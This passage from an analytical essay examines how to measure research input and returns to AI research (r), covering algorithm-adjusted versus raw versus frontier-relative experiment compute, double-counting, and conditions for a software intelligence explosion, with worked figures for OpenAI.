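| 2 | 109 | 20.3 | 88.7 | 4.4 | 4,400 | 88,700 |
| 3 | 359 | 91.1 | 268 | 2.9 | 2,900 | 268,000 |
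| 4 | 1,186 | 410 | 776 | 1.9 | 1,900 | 776,000 |

In four years, experiment compute grows 86-fold. The number of experiments also grows 86-fold if they can stay the same size in FLOP, but it falls by 79% if each has to stay at a thousandth of the flagship's compute. To keep the number at 9,000 in the second case, researchers would have to raise x from 1,000 to about 4,800, which means extending how far they can extrapolate by 48% a year.

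These growth rates cannot continue for long, because by year eight the largest run would need more compute than the lab has. Before then, the lab must buy chips faster or let its largest run grow more slowly. OpenAI's count may already have started rising in 2025, when its R&D compute grew but its final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

A fall in the world's count also doesn't mean that individual labs ran short of large experiments. Suppose a lab used to spend $1 million on its flagship run and now spends $100 million. If it always spends half as much on experiments as on the flagship, and each experiment is a thousandth of the flagship's size, it can run 500 experiments in both cases. The field might still run fewer in total, and secretive labs learn less from one another's results, but each lab's research could continue as before.

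Davidson suspects, without much confidence, that labs scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute. He thinks OpenAI's largest runs used well under 10% of its compute in 2015, but that this is no longer true. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 suggests that any change was smaller than this implies. It puts all of OpenAI's final runs together at about 7% of its compute spending that year, including inference, so the largest single run took less.

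Staff growth can also offset a falling experiment count. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at frontier labs has grown two- to threefold a year. If the lab in the table expanded its staff 2.5-fold a year, research input F would still grow by about 5% a year under Cobb-Douglas with a compute elasticity of two thirds. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't refute the measure, but the measure's defenders still have to explain why algorithmic efficiency was improving severalfold a year while research input, by this count, barely grew.

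### Eight orders of magnitude

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised another historical argument in response to Davidson, about whether labor and compute are complements. He points out that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, while human labor in frontier research has grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, such a large shift in their ratio should have made one of them a hard limit.

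Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.7 and the two are in balance today, so that 1% more of either raises research input by 0.5%. Greenblatt's figures imply that compute has grown about 30,000 times more than labor since 2012. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research input by only about 1%. Few people would accept that researchers mattered so little. Either labor and compute substitute for each other more easily than this elasticity implies, or raw compute is the wrong input.

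Davidson found the argument persuasive against raw compute but less so against the frontier-relative count. He defines a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1% of the flagship's compute, and guesses that the number labs can run has fallen slightly over the past decade. He estimates that labor has grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after adjusting for duplicated effort and falling average quality. With a tenfold rise in labor and a constant experiment count, the same formula implies that doubling the staff would have raised research input by about 60% a decade ago and would raise it by 38% today, both of which are believable.

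Counting experiments relative to frontier training runs also helps explain why labs still spend so much on compute. If labor and raw compute were strong complements, cheaper chips should have reduced the share of their budgets that labs spend on compute. But labs that need a certain number of near-frontier experiments have to keep buying more chips as frontier training runs grow.

This defense works only if effective labor has grown modestly, but Greenblatt's own adjusted figure is closer to a hundredfold. With a constant experiment count, doubling the number of experiments in 2012 would then have raised research input by only about 8%. With his unadjusted labor figure, the increase would have been about 2%, which is nearly as implausible as the result for raw compute, except that the scarce input in 2012 would have been labor instead of compute.

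Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make a related argument using imaginary companies, one of which has as much compute as a current lab but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that if we expect this company to make substantially less progress, we should expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make substantially more. Davidson considers a similar thought experiment, with a lab staffed by slow-thinking aliens, to be probably the strongest objection to the near-frontier version of the bottleneck. The aliens could use extra compute to search automatically through many model designs or to run every test at a larger size, whereas if labor and experiments were strong complements, extra compute would be useless to them. Davidson does not think this settles the matter, since a defender of the bottleneck could insist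 that it would be useless.

It is also unclear why experiments should be measured against this year's largest training run. If a lab is trying to build an AI that can automate research, the relevant scale is the one that system will need, which doesn't change when the lab trains a bigger model this year. A strict rule that ideas count only when tested near the scale at which they will be used would also make most past research worthless for future models, yet labs still train transformers, which were developed at a much smaller scale. It is more defensible to claim that old discoveries still work in larger models, but that finding new ones takes increasingly large experiments.

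### How well small runs predict large ones

Chan and colleagues say the limited available data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They say it is unclear whether they do, and Cunningham and colleagues also list this as unknown.

Chan and colleagues note, as a reason for optimism, that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. They cite two papers, from 2020 and 2022, on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. But the second paper overturned the first one's advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Scaling laws also mostly predict how a known design will perform when enlarged. Predicting whether a new design will beat the old one requires comparing two such predictions, each with its own error.

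Small runs can reveal how an algorithm's advantage changes with scale. In MIT experiments described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A researcher would have had to test both sizes to see the advantage growing, but these runs were millions of times smaller than a flagship training run.

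The size of the advantage at the frontier is much harder to predict. Those two measurements imply that it grows 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, while the exponents in the previous section imply 1.9-fold. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the two rates give estimates that differ by a factor of about eight. Both estimates favor the transformer, so a lab choosing between the two designs would have chosen correctly with either. Small runs are less reliable when the competing methods are close, or when a method helps small models but hurts large ones.

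Rough evidence from Barnett's catalog suggests that experiments have grown more slowly than frontier training runs. Compute per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year, while frontier runs grew four- to fivefold. If the experiments in the table started at a thousandth of the flagship run's size and grew 2.53-fold a year, the lab could run about 19,000 of them in year four, up from 9,000. At the ends of Barnett's confidence interval, the figure would be about 5,900 or 65,000.

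This calculation treats Barnett's totals as if they were the sizes of single experiments. The catalog also omits the larger tests that labs run on an idea before putting it into a flagship model, and those tests are the most likely to grow along with frontier training runs.

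## How much does the choice change the estimated returns to research?

Since r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research input, adjusting compute for better algorithms lowers r, and counting experiments relative to ever larger flagship runs raises it. For OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT, estimates of r from the same basic data range from about 0.6 to about 4.

### How the adjustment enters r

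To adjust for better algorithms, replace experiment compute K in the Cobb-Douglas formula with A^κ · K, where κ is the pass-through:

F_adj = (A^κ · K)^ε · L^(1−ε) = A^(κε) · F_raw

Adjusted research input is raw research input times A^(κε), so it grows faster by κε · g_A. Dividing both growth rates by g_A gives

1/r_adj = 1/r_raw + κε

This version of the derivation relies on steady growth, but the research equation gives the same result without that assumption. With adjusted input, it reads

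dA/dt = A^(1−β_adj) · (A^(κε) · F_raw)^λ = A^(1−β_adj+λκε) · F_raw^λ

An analyst who fits the equation to raw input will therefore find the same λ but a smaller β:

β_raw = β_adj − λκε

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives the identity again. Under the adjusted measure, ideas quickly get harder to find, but labs partly make up for this by running more experiments on the same chips. The raw measure doesn't count those extra experiments as input, so the difficulty of finding ideas appears to rise more slowly. The adjustment therefore attributes more of past progress to greater research effort and less to ideas being easy to find.

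Both versions fit past data equally well because they are the same equation with the terms grouped differently. Determining κ therefore requires evidence about the experiments themselves rather than better data on A, K and L.

### OpenAI after ChatGPT

Ho and Whitfill estimated growth rates for OpenAI from November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, to 2025. In log points a year, they put the growth of compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year), of staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (threefold). With a compute elasticity ε of 0.67, the raw measure gives

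g_F = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r_raw = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Ho and Whitfill supply the formula and inputs for this raw estimate. They did not adjust compute for better algorithms or apply the frontier-relative count here, so the remaining figures are new calculations from their inputs.

At κ = 0.5, the identity adds 0.335 to 1/r, which lowers r to 0.72. At κ = 1, it adds 0.67, which lowers r to 0.58. The MIT experiments on small models suggest κ = 0.37, which gives r = 0.77.

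The frontier-relative count moves r the other way. If T is again the compute of the largest training run, and experiments stay at a fixed fraction of it,

1/r_frontier = 1/r_raw − ε · g_T/g_A

If the count stays constant, as Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed, T grows as fast as K and research input grows only through added staff. Input growth is then 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28, and r is 3.9.

That high figure depends on the count staying constant. If OpenAI's largest run had doubled each year while K grew by 1.3 log points a year, the count would have risen by 0.61 log points a year and r would be 1.6. If the count had fallen as fast as in the worked example of the lab whose largest run outgrows its compute, research input would barely have grown and r would exceed 40, which is too high to take literally. Dividing by a growth rate near zero turns small changes in the data into huge changes in the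 estimate, so the frontier-relative measure requires much better data than the other two.

### Weaknesses in the inputs

The compute figure comes from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, which is an imperfect proxy for experiment compute. A dollar buys more FLOP each year as chips improve, so spending understates the growth in operations. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over 2024 and 2025 implies growth of 1.42 log points a year, which would lower raw r to 0.89. But OpenAI uses a growing share of its compute to serve customers. Its spending on R&D compute was on course to grow by only 0.59 log points from 2024 to 2025, which would raise raw r to 1.6. Raw r could therefore be above or below 1, even without adjusting for algorithms.

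Final training runs are a smaller problem because they are such a small part of R&D compute spending that even a large change in their share would have had little effect on the growth of K.

The staff figure comes from OpenAI's headcount, which includes people who are not researchers. It also leaves out AI agents that do research work, a larger omission now than in 2023. Tadepalli cites a similar growth rate of 0.88 for AI labs generally and treats anything from 0.64 to 1.15 as plausible. As staff growth rises across that range, raw r falls only from 1.02 to 0.88, because staff has a weight of one third. With a constant frontier-relative count, staff is the only input that grows, so r falls from 5.2 to 2.9.

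The elasticity of 0.67 comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill also calculated the share more carefully, counting only research staff, including their equity and using a broader definition of R&D. This gave about 75%, and they averaged the two shares.

The true share may be higher, because the $1 billion was only part of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for all R&D compute would make the share 88% if salaries were the only other cost, but including equity would lower it. The shares at two Chinese companies are closer to the original estimate. Compute made up 75% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and 72% at Z.ai in the first half, according to figures Epoch AI took from their stock-market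 filings. Those staff costs cover all employees, so compute's share of research spending alone would be somewhat higher.

Raising ε from 0.59 to 0.88 hardly affects the raw estimate, which falls from 0.99 to 0.88, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. It lowers the fully adjusted estimate from 0.62 to 0.50 and raises the constant-count estimate from 3.2 to about 11. A larger weight on compute makes how it is counted matter more. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These reports would help researchers estimate the weight.

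The efficiency figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose data run from 2012 to 2023. The numerator of r therefore mostly covers the years before ChatGPT, while the denominator covers the years after. This mismatch is harmless only if efficiency grew at a constant rate across both periods.

All the inputs also leave out research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which computer vision researchers developed. Ho and Whitfill think labor and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so counting universities too would lower input growth and raise r. They acknowledge that outside ideas may matter less if many don't work at the scale of frontier models.

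### Estimates that leave compute out

Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the number of published papers on language models. This gave an r of 1.89 (90% interval: 1.07 to 3.21), about twice the raw estimate from OpenAI's growth rates.

Counting papers raises the same problem, even though the count doesn't include compute directly. If better algorithms help researchers publish more by reducing the compute each experiment needs, the count already includes some of the benefit of those algorithms. It then works like an adjusted measure with an unknown κ. The count probably gives a higher r because the number of papers grew more slowly than OpenAI's hardware and staff.

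Tadepalli uses only labor as the input and gets an r of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86. The efficiency figure mainly measures how quickly inference gets cheaper. With Ho and Whitfill's efficiency and staff figures, the same method would give 1.29. κ makes no difference here because compute has no weight, but we can learn little from the result about labs whose progress depends on experiments.

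Because it leaves compute out, Tadepalli's analysis probably also understates how much of the uncertainty comes from research input. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in the model, while learning the growth of research input would remove only 11%. But the model allows input growth to vary only between 0.64 and 1.15. With OpenAI's figures, switching from a constant frontier-relative count to fully adjusted compute raises input growth from 0.28 to 1.89.

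### What if efficiency has grown tenfold a year?

The threefold rate may be too low. Epoch AI lists later estimates, mostly for pretraining, with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold is within that range. These estimates all come from observing existing models, and some have serious problems. For example, one of Ho's papers assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. His coauthor Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

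The table applies the identity to a range of rates, with the growth of hardware and staff unchanged. The twofold and fiftyfold columns use the ends of Ho's 80% interval.

| Measure of experiment compute | r at 2-fold a year | r at 3-fold | r at 10-fold | r at 50-fold | Upper limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (κ = 0) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 3.4 | none |
| Adjusted, κ = 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
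| Adjusted, κ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted, κ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Frontier-relative, constant count | 2.5 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 14 | none |

Ho expects that increasing the yearly factor from 3 to 10 would raise estimates of r several-fold. In the steady-growth formula, the raw estimate only about doubles, because r depends on the logarithm of that factor, and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. The fully adjusted estimate rises by less than half, from 0.58 to 0.85.

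The adjusted estimate changes less because a higher g_A raises both its numerator and its denominator. At κ = 1, overstating g_A by 10% overstates r by about 6% with threefold growth and about 4% with tenfold growth.

The identity also puts an upper limit on the adjusted estimate. As long as hardware and staff are growing, 1/r_raw is positive, so r_adj must be below 1/(κε). At κ = 1 and ε = 0.67, the limit is 1.5, so an r of 2 is impossible under full adjustment, however fast algorithms have improved. A lab would reach the limit if its efficiency rose steadily with no new chips or staff. Its raw input would not grow, so raw r would be infinite, but its adjusted input would grow 0.67 times as fast as its efficiency. Dividing efficiency growth by adjusted input growth would then give 1.5, however fast efficiency rose.

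An adjusted estimate can therefore look precise even when it contains little information. Across Ho's whole interval, fully adjusted r ranges from 0.43 to 1.04 and raw r from 0.60 to 3.4, but the narrower adjusted range doesn't mean progress was measured more accurately.

Ho points out that these estimates of r also count any gains from scaling up training runs as results of research. As an extreme case, suppose the right numerator is the factor of 1.5 a year that Cunningham and colleagues report for small models. Raw r would then be 0.35. This probably overcorrects, since some researchers look for methods that work only in large models, but it shows that uncertainty about what A measures can matter as much as the choice of compute unit.

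### The same error on both sides of a regression

Dividing one average growth rate by another uses very little data. An improvement would be to collect growth rates for many labs or research areas and see whether those with faster-growing research input also had faster-growing efficiency. If each lab or area was growing steadily and all shared the same r, the slope of the fitted line would be an estimate of r.

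Random errors in measuring A make the estimate less precise but don't bias it when research input is measured in raw compute. When input is measured in adjusted compute, the same errors affect both measured progress and measured input, creating a spurious positive correlation between them. For example, at κ = 1 and ε = 0.67, an analyst who overstates a lab's efficiency growth by 0.10 will also overstate its research input growth by 0.067.

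Imagine that research input had no effect whatever on progress, that efficiency really grew at the same rate in every lab, and that all the measured differences were random errors. Let s be the spread of those errors divided by the spread of raw input growth across labs, both measured as standard deviations. With a large sample, the fitted slope would be

slope = κε · s² / (1 + (κε · s)²)

At κ = 1 and ε = 0.67, errors as widely spread as raw input growth (s = 1) give a slope of 0.46. If they are twice as widely spread, the slope is 0.96, the same as the raw estimate for OpenAI. This would look like evidence of substantial returns to research, even though the data contain none. As the errors grow further, the slope approaches 1/(κε), the same limit as before.

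The problem is serious for AI because estimates of A differ so much. Adding more labs would not fix it, since a larger sample only makes the false slope look more certain. An analyst could avoid it by measuring the efficiency of experiments separately, so that errors in the two series were unrelated.

### Precedents in economics

Economists have argued about the same kind of adjustment since the 1960s. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) argued that most of this unexplained growth came from measuring inputs badly.

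A study of the American private economy from 1945 to 1965 started with simple counts of workers and capital. On this basis, output grew by 3.49% a year, inputs by 1.83% and productivity by 1.60%. The study then adjusted for hours worked and for how heavily firms used their machines, weighted types of capital by what it would cost to rent them, and weighted workers by schooling, using differences in pay. After these corrections, input growth rose to 3.47% and productivity growth fell to 0.10%.

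Only some of the corrections adjusted for quality. The correction for how intensively firms used labor and machines lowered estimated productivity growth from 1.41% to 0.96% a year. It resembles counting more compute input for a lab when its chips are idle less often. The schooling correction, which is closer to adjusting compute for better algorithms, lowered growth from 0.58% to 0.10%. The result also depended on the period, since productivity growth for 1953 to 1965 was still 0.72% a year after all the corrections.

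The economist Edward Denison disputed their conclusion. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* (2021), Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study over the next five years and gave productivity a much larger role. Crediting more quality to inputs still left less growth for productivity to explain, but the size of this effect depended on details of measurement.

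Denison had also objected that counting every gain in the productivity of workers or machines as more input removes knowledge as a source of growth by definition, since new knowledge raises output through such gains. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that they had not done this. They accepted a quality adjustment only when separate evidence supported it, such as the relative prices of different kinds of labor or machine. For instance, whether to measure fuel by heat content instead of weight would depend on evidence about what different fuels contribute to production. Without new evidence, they wrote, any change in measured productivity is "simply definitional".

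Multiplying experiment compute by A, on the assumption that κ = 1, comes close to what they warned against, because it uses the measure of output to adjust an input. r still has meaning, since staff and chips count separately, but the adjustment puts an upper limit of 1.5 on it. The alternative is to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given experiment falls. The nearest available estimate is a factor of 1.5 a year for small models, or 0.41 in log points, so research input grows by 1.15 + 0.67 × 0.41 = 1.42. Then r is 0.77 if efficiency at the frontier triples each year and 1.6 if it grows tenfold. The upper limit no longer applies, because a higher estimate for frontier models doesn't automatically raise research input. The factor of 1.5 is an imperfect measure, since it comes from tiny models and covers only pretraining.

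The 1967 paper also dealt with an error that affects both output and input. An economy produces machines and uses them in production. When Jorgenson and Griliches corrected price indexes that had overstated inflation in buildings and equipment, output growth rose from 3.39% to 3.59%, but productivity growth fell from 1.49% to 1.41%. Input growth had risen by more because capital was a larger share of inputs than new investment was of output. The weights are reversed in AI research. Algorithmic efficiency is all of the output but has a weight of only κε in the input, so a higher estimate of its growth still raises r.

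Similar adjustments have changed estimates of the returns to ordinary corporate research. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) review studies of French manufacturers in which accounting for workers' qualifications halved the estimated effect of R&D on output in comparisons between firms. Firms that did more R&D also employed more highly qualified people, and some of what those people contributed had been counted as an effect of R&D in the simpler estimates. Adjusting output can matter as much. In one American study they describe, the estimated rate of return to R&D fell from 35.7% to 13.4% without the computer industry, the only one whose official output prices accounted for improvements in quality.

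Actual double-counting, a different problem, occurs when a company's scientists and laboratory equipment appear both in its R&D figures and in its ordinary labor and capital. Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to R&D*, found that this biased measured residual growth, the part of growth usually credited to R&D, downward by as much as 30% in postwar American manufacturing. Hall and colleagues explain that the remedy is to remove the R&D component from the ordinary inputs.

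Algorithm-adjusted compute doesn't count any chip or researcher twice. It multiplies the chip count by an estimate of how much more each chip's work achieves, so there is no double counting to subtract, though the estimate of κ may be wrong. An analyst would come closer to Schankerman's case by counting AI coding agents as research labor while also leaving the compute that runs them in K. This mistake is easy to make because labs report their R&D compute as a single total, and it would lower r whichever unit of compute the analyst used.

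## When is it double-counting to put efficiency gains in both input and output?

A gain in algorithmic efficiency can correctly count as both an output and an input of AI research. The output is the better algorithm, and the input is the extra research a lab can then do on the same chips by running more AI researchers or more experiments. A calculation is wrong only if it counts one of these effects twice or omits it.

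### How efficiency feeds back into research

Cunningham and colleagues offer a general method, which is to list every route by which algorithmic efficiency, A, affects its own rate of improvement, dA/dt. For each route, they calculate the percentage change in dA/dt when A rises by 1%, then add up the results. If the total is above 1, dA/dt rises by a larger percentage than A, so the growth rate of A increases.

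Suppose hardware is fixed, research input is Cobb-Douglas, and AI systems do all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets AI labor equal to compute times efficiency (A), so with fixed hardware the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but not smarter.

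The table lists the routes, with κ again standing for the pass-through from algorithmic efficiency to experiments per FLOP.

| Route from A to dA/dt | Adjusted compute | Raw compute |
|---|---|---|
| Past discoveries make new ones harder to find | 1 − β_adj | 1 − β_raw |
| Each FLOP pays for more experiments | λκε | included in the row above |
| The same chips run more AI researchers | λ(1−ε) | λ(1−ε) |

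The two columns have the same total because β_raw = β_adj − λκε, as the previous section showed.

### Why the raw and adjusted tests agree

With raw compute, K stays fixed, and Ho and Whitfill's condition for accelerating progress applies:

(1−ε) · r_raw > 1

With fully adjusted compute (κ = 1), experiments and labor both grow in proportion to A, so F does too. The condition becomes

r_adj > 1

These look like different requirements, since r_raw has to clear a higher bar than r_adj. The identity that links the two estimates, 1/r_adj = 1/r_raw + ε, shows that they are the same:

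r_adj > 1

1/r_raw + ε < 1

1/r_raw < 1 − ε

(1−ε) · r_raw > 1

Each line is equivalent to the one before it. The proof also works for partial pass-through, where the adjusted condition is (1 − ε + κε) · r_adj > 1 and the identity is 1/r_adj = 1/r_raw + κε, so κε cancels.

The condition can also be written without r:

g_A > g_L + (ε/(1−ε)) · g_K

Here the growth rates are for efficiency, human staff and raw experiment compute in the years before automation. After automation, labs lose the growth from hiring people and buying chips, and gain a workforce that grows as fast as A. The condition is that the gain outweighs the loss. Pass-through doesn't appear because better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs at the same rate relative to A before and after automation.

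With the growth rates for OpenAI after ChatGPT, the right-hand side is 3.49, so efficiency would have had to improve about 33-fold a year to meet the condition under either measure. If efficiency improves threefold a year, (1−ε) · r_raw is 0.32 and r_adj is 0.58. If it improves fiftyfold, they are 1.12 and 1.04. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, but their distances from 1 are not comparable, so the 0.58 does not mean that OpenAI was closer to the threshold under the adjusted measure.

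A result below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress when AI first takes over research. Forethought's median guess is that replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would make software progress eight times faster at first. Whether the result is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down from there.

### Two ways to mix the measures

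A calculation can go wrong when an analyst estimates r with one measure and forecasts with the other. The table shows the four combinations, with κ = 1.

| | Forecast holds experiment input fixed | Forecast lets experiments multiply with A |
|---|---|---|
| **r estimated with raw compute** | Consistent: (1−ε) · r_raw > 1 | Counts the gain twice: r_raw > 1. Overstates acceleration. |
| **r estimated with adjusted compute** | Omits the gain: (1−ε) · r_adj > 1. Understates acceleration. | Consistent: r_adj > 1 |

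The top-left combination can hold experiment input fixed, even though better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, because r_raw already includes that effect. r_raw is higher than r_adj because it counts this effect as higher research productivity instead of more input.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and r_raw = 1.5. The raw test gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is below 1, so progress slows down. The adjusted test leads to the same conclusion, because r_adj is 0.86. An analyst who keeps the raw estimate but lets experiments grow in proportion to A counts the gain twice, gets 1.5, and forecasts an explosion.

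The difference is large even over a few doublings. Forethought uses λ = 0.6, though it notes that it knows of no good evidence for this value. With λ = 0.6, the routes add up to 0.9 under the consistent calculation, so each doubling of A takes 7% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes 1.9 times as long as the first. The mixed calculation counts the experiment route twice, which raises the total to 1.2, so the tenth doubling takes less than a third as long as the first.

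The opposite mistake, using the adjusted estimate while holding experiment input fixed, can make an analyst miss an explosion. Let ε = 0.5 and r_raw = 3. The raw test gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the adjusted test gives r_adj = 1.2. Both are above 1, so progress accelerates. An analyst who makes this mistake gets 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which is below 1. The adjusted estimate already attributes part of past progress to experiments needing less compute, but the analyst assumes that the compute needed per experiment stops falling.

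Estimates for real labs are close enough to the threshold for double-counting to matter. If OpenAI's efficiency grew tenfold a year, r_raw would be 2.0. The consistent tests would give 0.66 and 0.85, while counting the gain twice would give 2.0.

This also limits where we can apply Davidson's point, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that better algorithms allow more experiments. Davidson was answering the claim that compute and labor are strong complements. The point is not an objection to a Cobb-Douglas forecast that uses r_raw, because the estimate of r_raw already includes the extra experiments.

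### Estimates based on papers

Pass-through cancels only when the analyst calculates research input from chips and staff. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 counts published papers instead, so it works like an adjusted measure with an unknown κ. To allow for fixed compute, they multiply all their estimates by 1 − ε, which is about a third. This is the consistent raw calculation for their estimate based on OpenAI's compute and staff, but it is correct for the paper count only if researchers did not write more papers because experiments needed less compute.

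If the number of papers instead tracks research input exactly, including the effect of cheaper experiments, the right multiplier is 1 − ε + κε. The result is then 0.62 at κ = 0, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, 1.09 at κ = 0.37, the value implied by the MIT experiments on small models, and 1.89 at κ = 1. The verdict changes at a κ of about 0.3, where the result crosses 1.

This means that analysts who rely on paper counts need to know κ, while those who use raw compute and staff don't, as long as κ stays constant. It doesn't show that an explosion is likely, because the estimate has a wide margin of error and papers are a crude measure of research.

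### When pass-through changes

If pass-through differs between the years used for the estimate and the years of the forecast, it no longer cancels. The correct condition becomes

(1 − ε + (κ_future − κ_past) · ε) · r_raw > 1

Only the change in κ matters. At ε = 0.5 and r_raw = 1.5, a slowdown would become an acceleration if κ rose by more than a third. With OpenAI's growth rates, κ would have to rise by about 0.25 if efficiency gains were tenfold a year, and by more than 1 if they were threefold.

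κ could rise if labs with fixed hardware looked for methods that suit small experiments, or fall as the experiments that don't get cheaper take up more of the compute. Take the earlier example of a lab that splits its experiment compute evenly between work with a pass-through of 1 and work with a pass-through of 0. Its κ starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/6 by the time A has grown fivefold. If κ was also 0.5 in the past, and ε = 0.5 and r_raw = 3, progress accelerates at first but starts to slow after that fivefold gain. An analyst using the raw test would wrongly predict that the acceleration continues.

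Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". In their example, which concerns algorithms instead of experiments, AI can improve only one of two necessary algorithms. The other eventually accounts for nearly all the compute, so further improvements to the first have almost no effect. They also note that some components have little room to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient, so improving it can at most double the number of experiments run on the same compute.

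### When experiments and AI labor improve at different rates

The simple test r_adj > 1 assumes that doubling A doubles both the number of experiments and the amount of AI labor. But A measures training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues point out that inference efficiency relates more directly to the number of AI researchers a lab can run. They also say nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

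Let η (eta) be the percentage rise in AI labor when A rises by 1%. Tadepalli includes a similar parameter to separate the general level of technology from the amount of research that each unit of inference compute can do. The raw condition becomes

(1−ε) · η · r_raw > 1

and the adjusted one becomes

(κε + (1−ε) · η) · r_adj > 1

Since κε still cancels, these two conditions agree, but r_adj > 1 is no longer equivalent to either. For example, at ε = 0.5, r_raw = 3 and η = 0.5, the raw test gives 0.75 and the full adjusted test gives 0.9. Both values are below 1, so both tests predict a slowdown, even though r_adj is 1.2.

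Unlike κ, η does not cancel. Humans did nearly all the research in the years these estimates cover, so we can infer little from the past growth of A about how much AI labor a further gain would provide. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings in the number of AI researchers, because a lab can use the gain to train more capable models. Toy machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With η = 2, the raw result for OpenAI at tenfold annual gains doubles from 0.66 to 1.32, which is enough to change the conclusion.

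### Limits to efficiency

The equations so far let A grow forever, which no real algorithm can do. Ord compares this to using an exponential curve to describe the early part of a process that eventually levels off. The model can be useful over a wide range of capabilities but fail near the limit.

Forethought models the limit by subtracting the same amount from r every time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. It guesses that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI able to automate AI research. This straight-line decline is a modeling choice, and its effect depends on which r it applies to.

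In the earlier example, ε = 0.5, r_raw = 3 and r_adj = 1.2. We now also assume a ceiling 20 doublings away, or about six orders of magnitude. If r_raw falls linearly to zero over those 20 doublings, it drops below its threshold of 2 after 6.7 doublings, when A has grown about a hundredfold. If r_adj falls linearly to zero instead, it drops below its threshold of 1 after 3.3 doublings, when A has grown only tenfold.

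Neither calculation counts anything twice. They disagree because r_adj is a nonlinear function of r_raw, so a linear decline in one is not a linear decline in the other. They would agree if an analyst chose a path for one and used the identity to calculate the other, but the analyst would still need a reason for choosing that path.

The equivalence also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, where the adjustment factors out of research input as A^(κε) and can be absorbed into β. The adjustment can't be separated this way when σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, differs from 1, because the importance of experiments then changes as AI labor grows.

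### Freezing the frontier-relative count

The frontier-relative count does more than regroup the same terms, because it also assumes that bigger flagship runs require bigger experiments. Switching to this measure can therefore change the conclusion even when the calculation is consistent.

Suppose a lab freezes both its experiment compute and the size of its largest run. The number of near-frontier experiments then stays constant while AI labor grows in proportion to A, so the condition is (1−ε) · r_frontier > 1. If that number was also constant in the past, r_frontier for OpenAI is about 3.9. Multiplying by 1−ε = 0.33 gives about 1.3, which is above the threshold.

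The elasticity ε has no effect on this result. With a constant count, r_frontier = g_A / ((1−ε) · g_L), and multiplying by 1−ε gives g_A / g_L, which is 1.29. Tadepalli's labor-only estimate of 1.07 has the same form.

Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth is therefore the right test for fixed hardware if the frontier-relative count is the right measure and stayed constant. If raw compute is the right measure, this division counts progress that came from buying chips as progress that came from staff, and the correct figure for OpenAI is 0.32, not 1.29.

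Forethought takes an intermediate position. It starts from an estimate of r based on the number of researchers and, after other adjustments, lowers it from about 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. The reduction is small partly because Forethought thinks extra compute has not increased the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. With raw compute, OpenAI's growth rates and Forethought's equal weights for labor and compute, r would fall from 4 to about 1.6.

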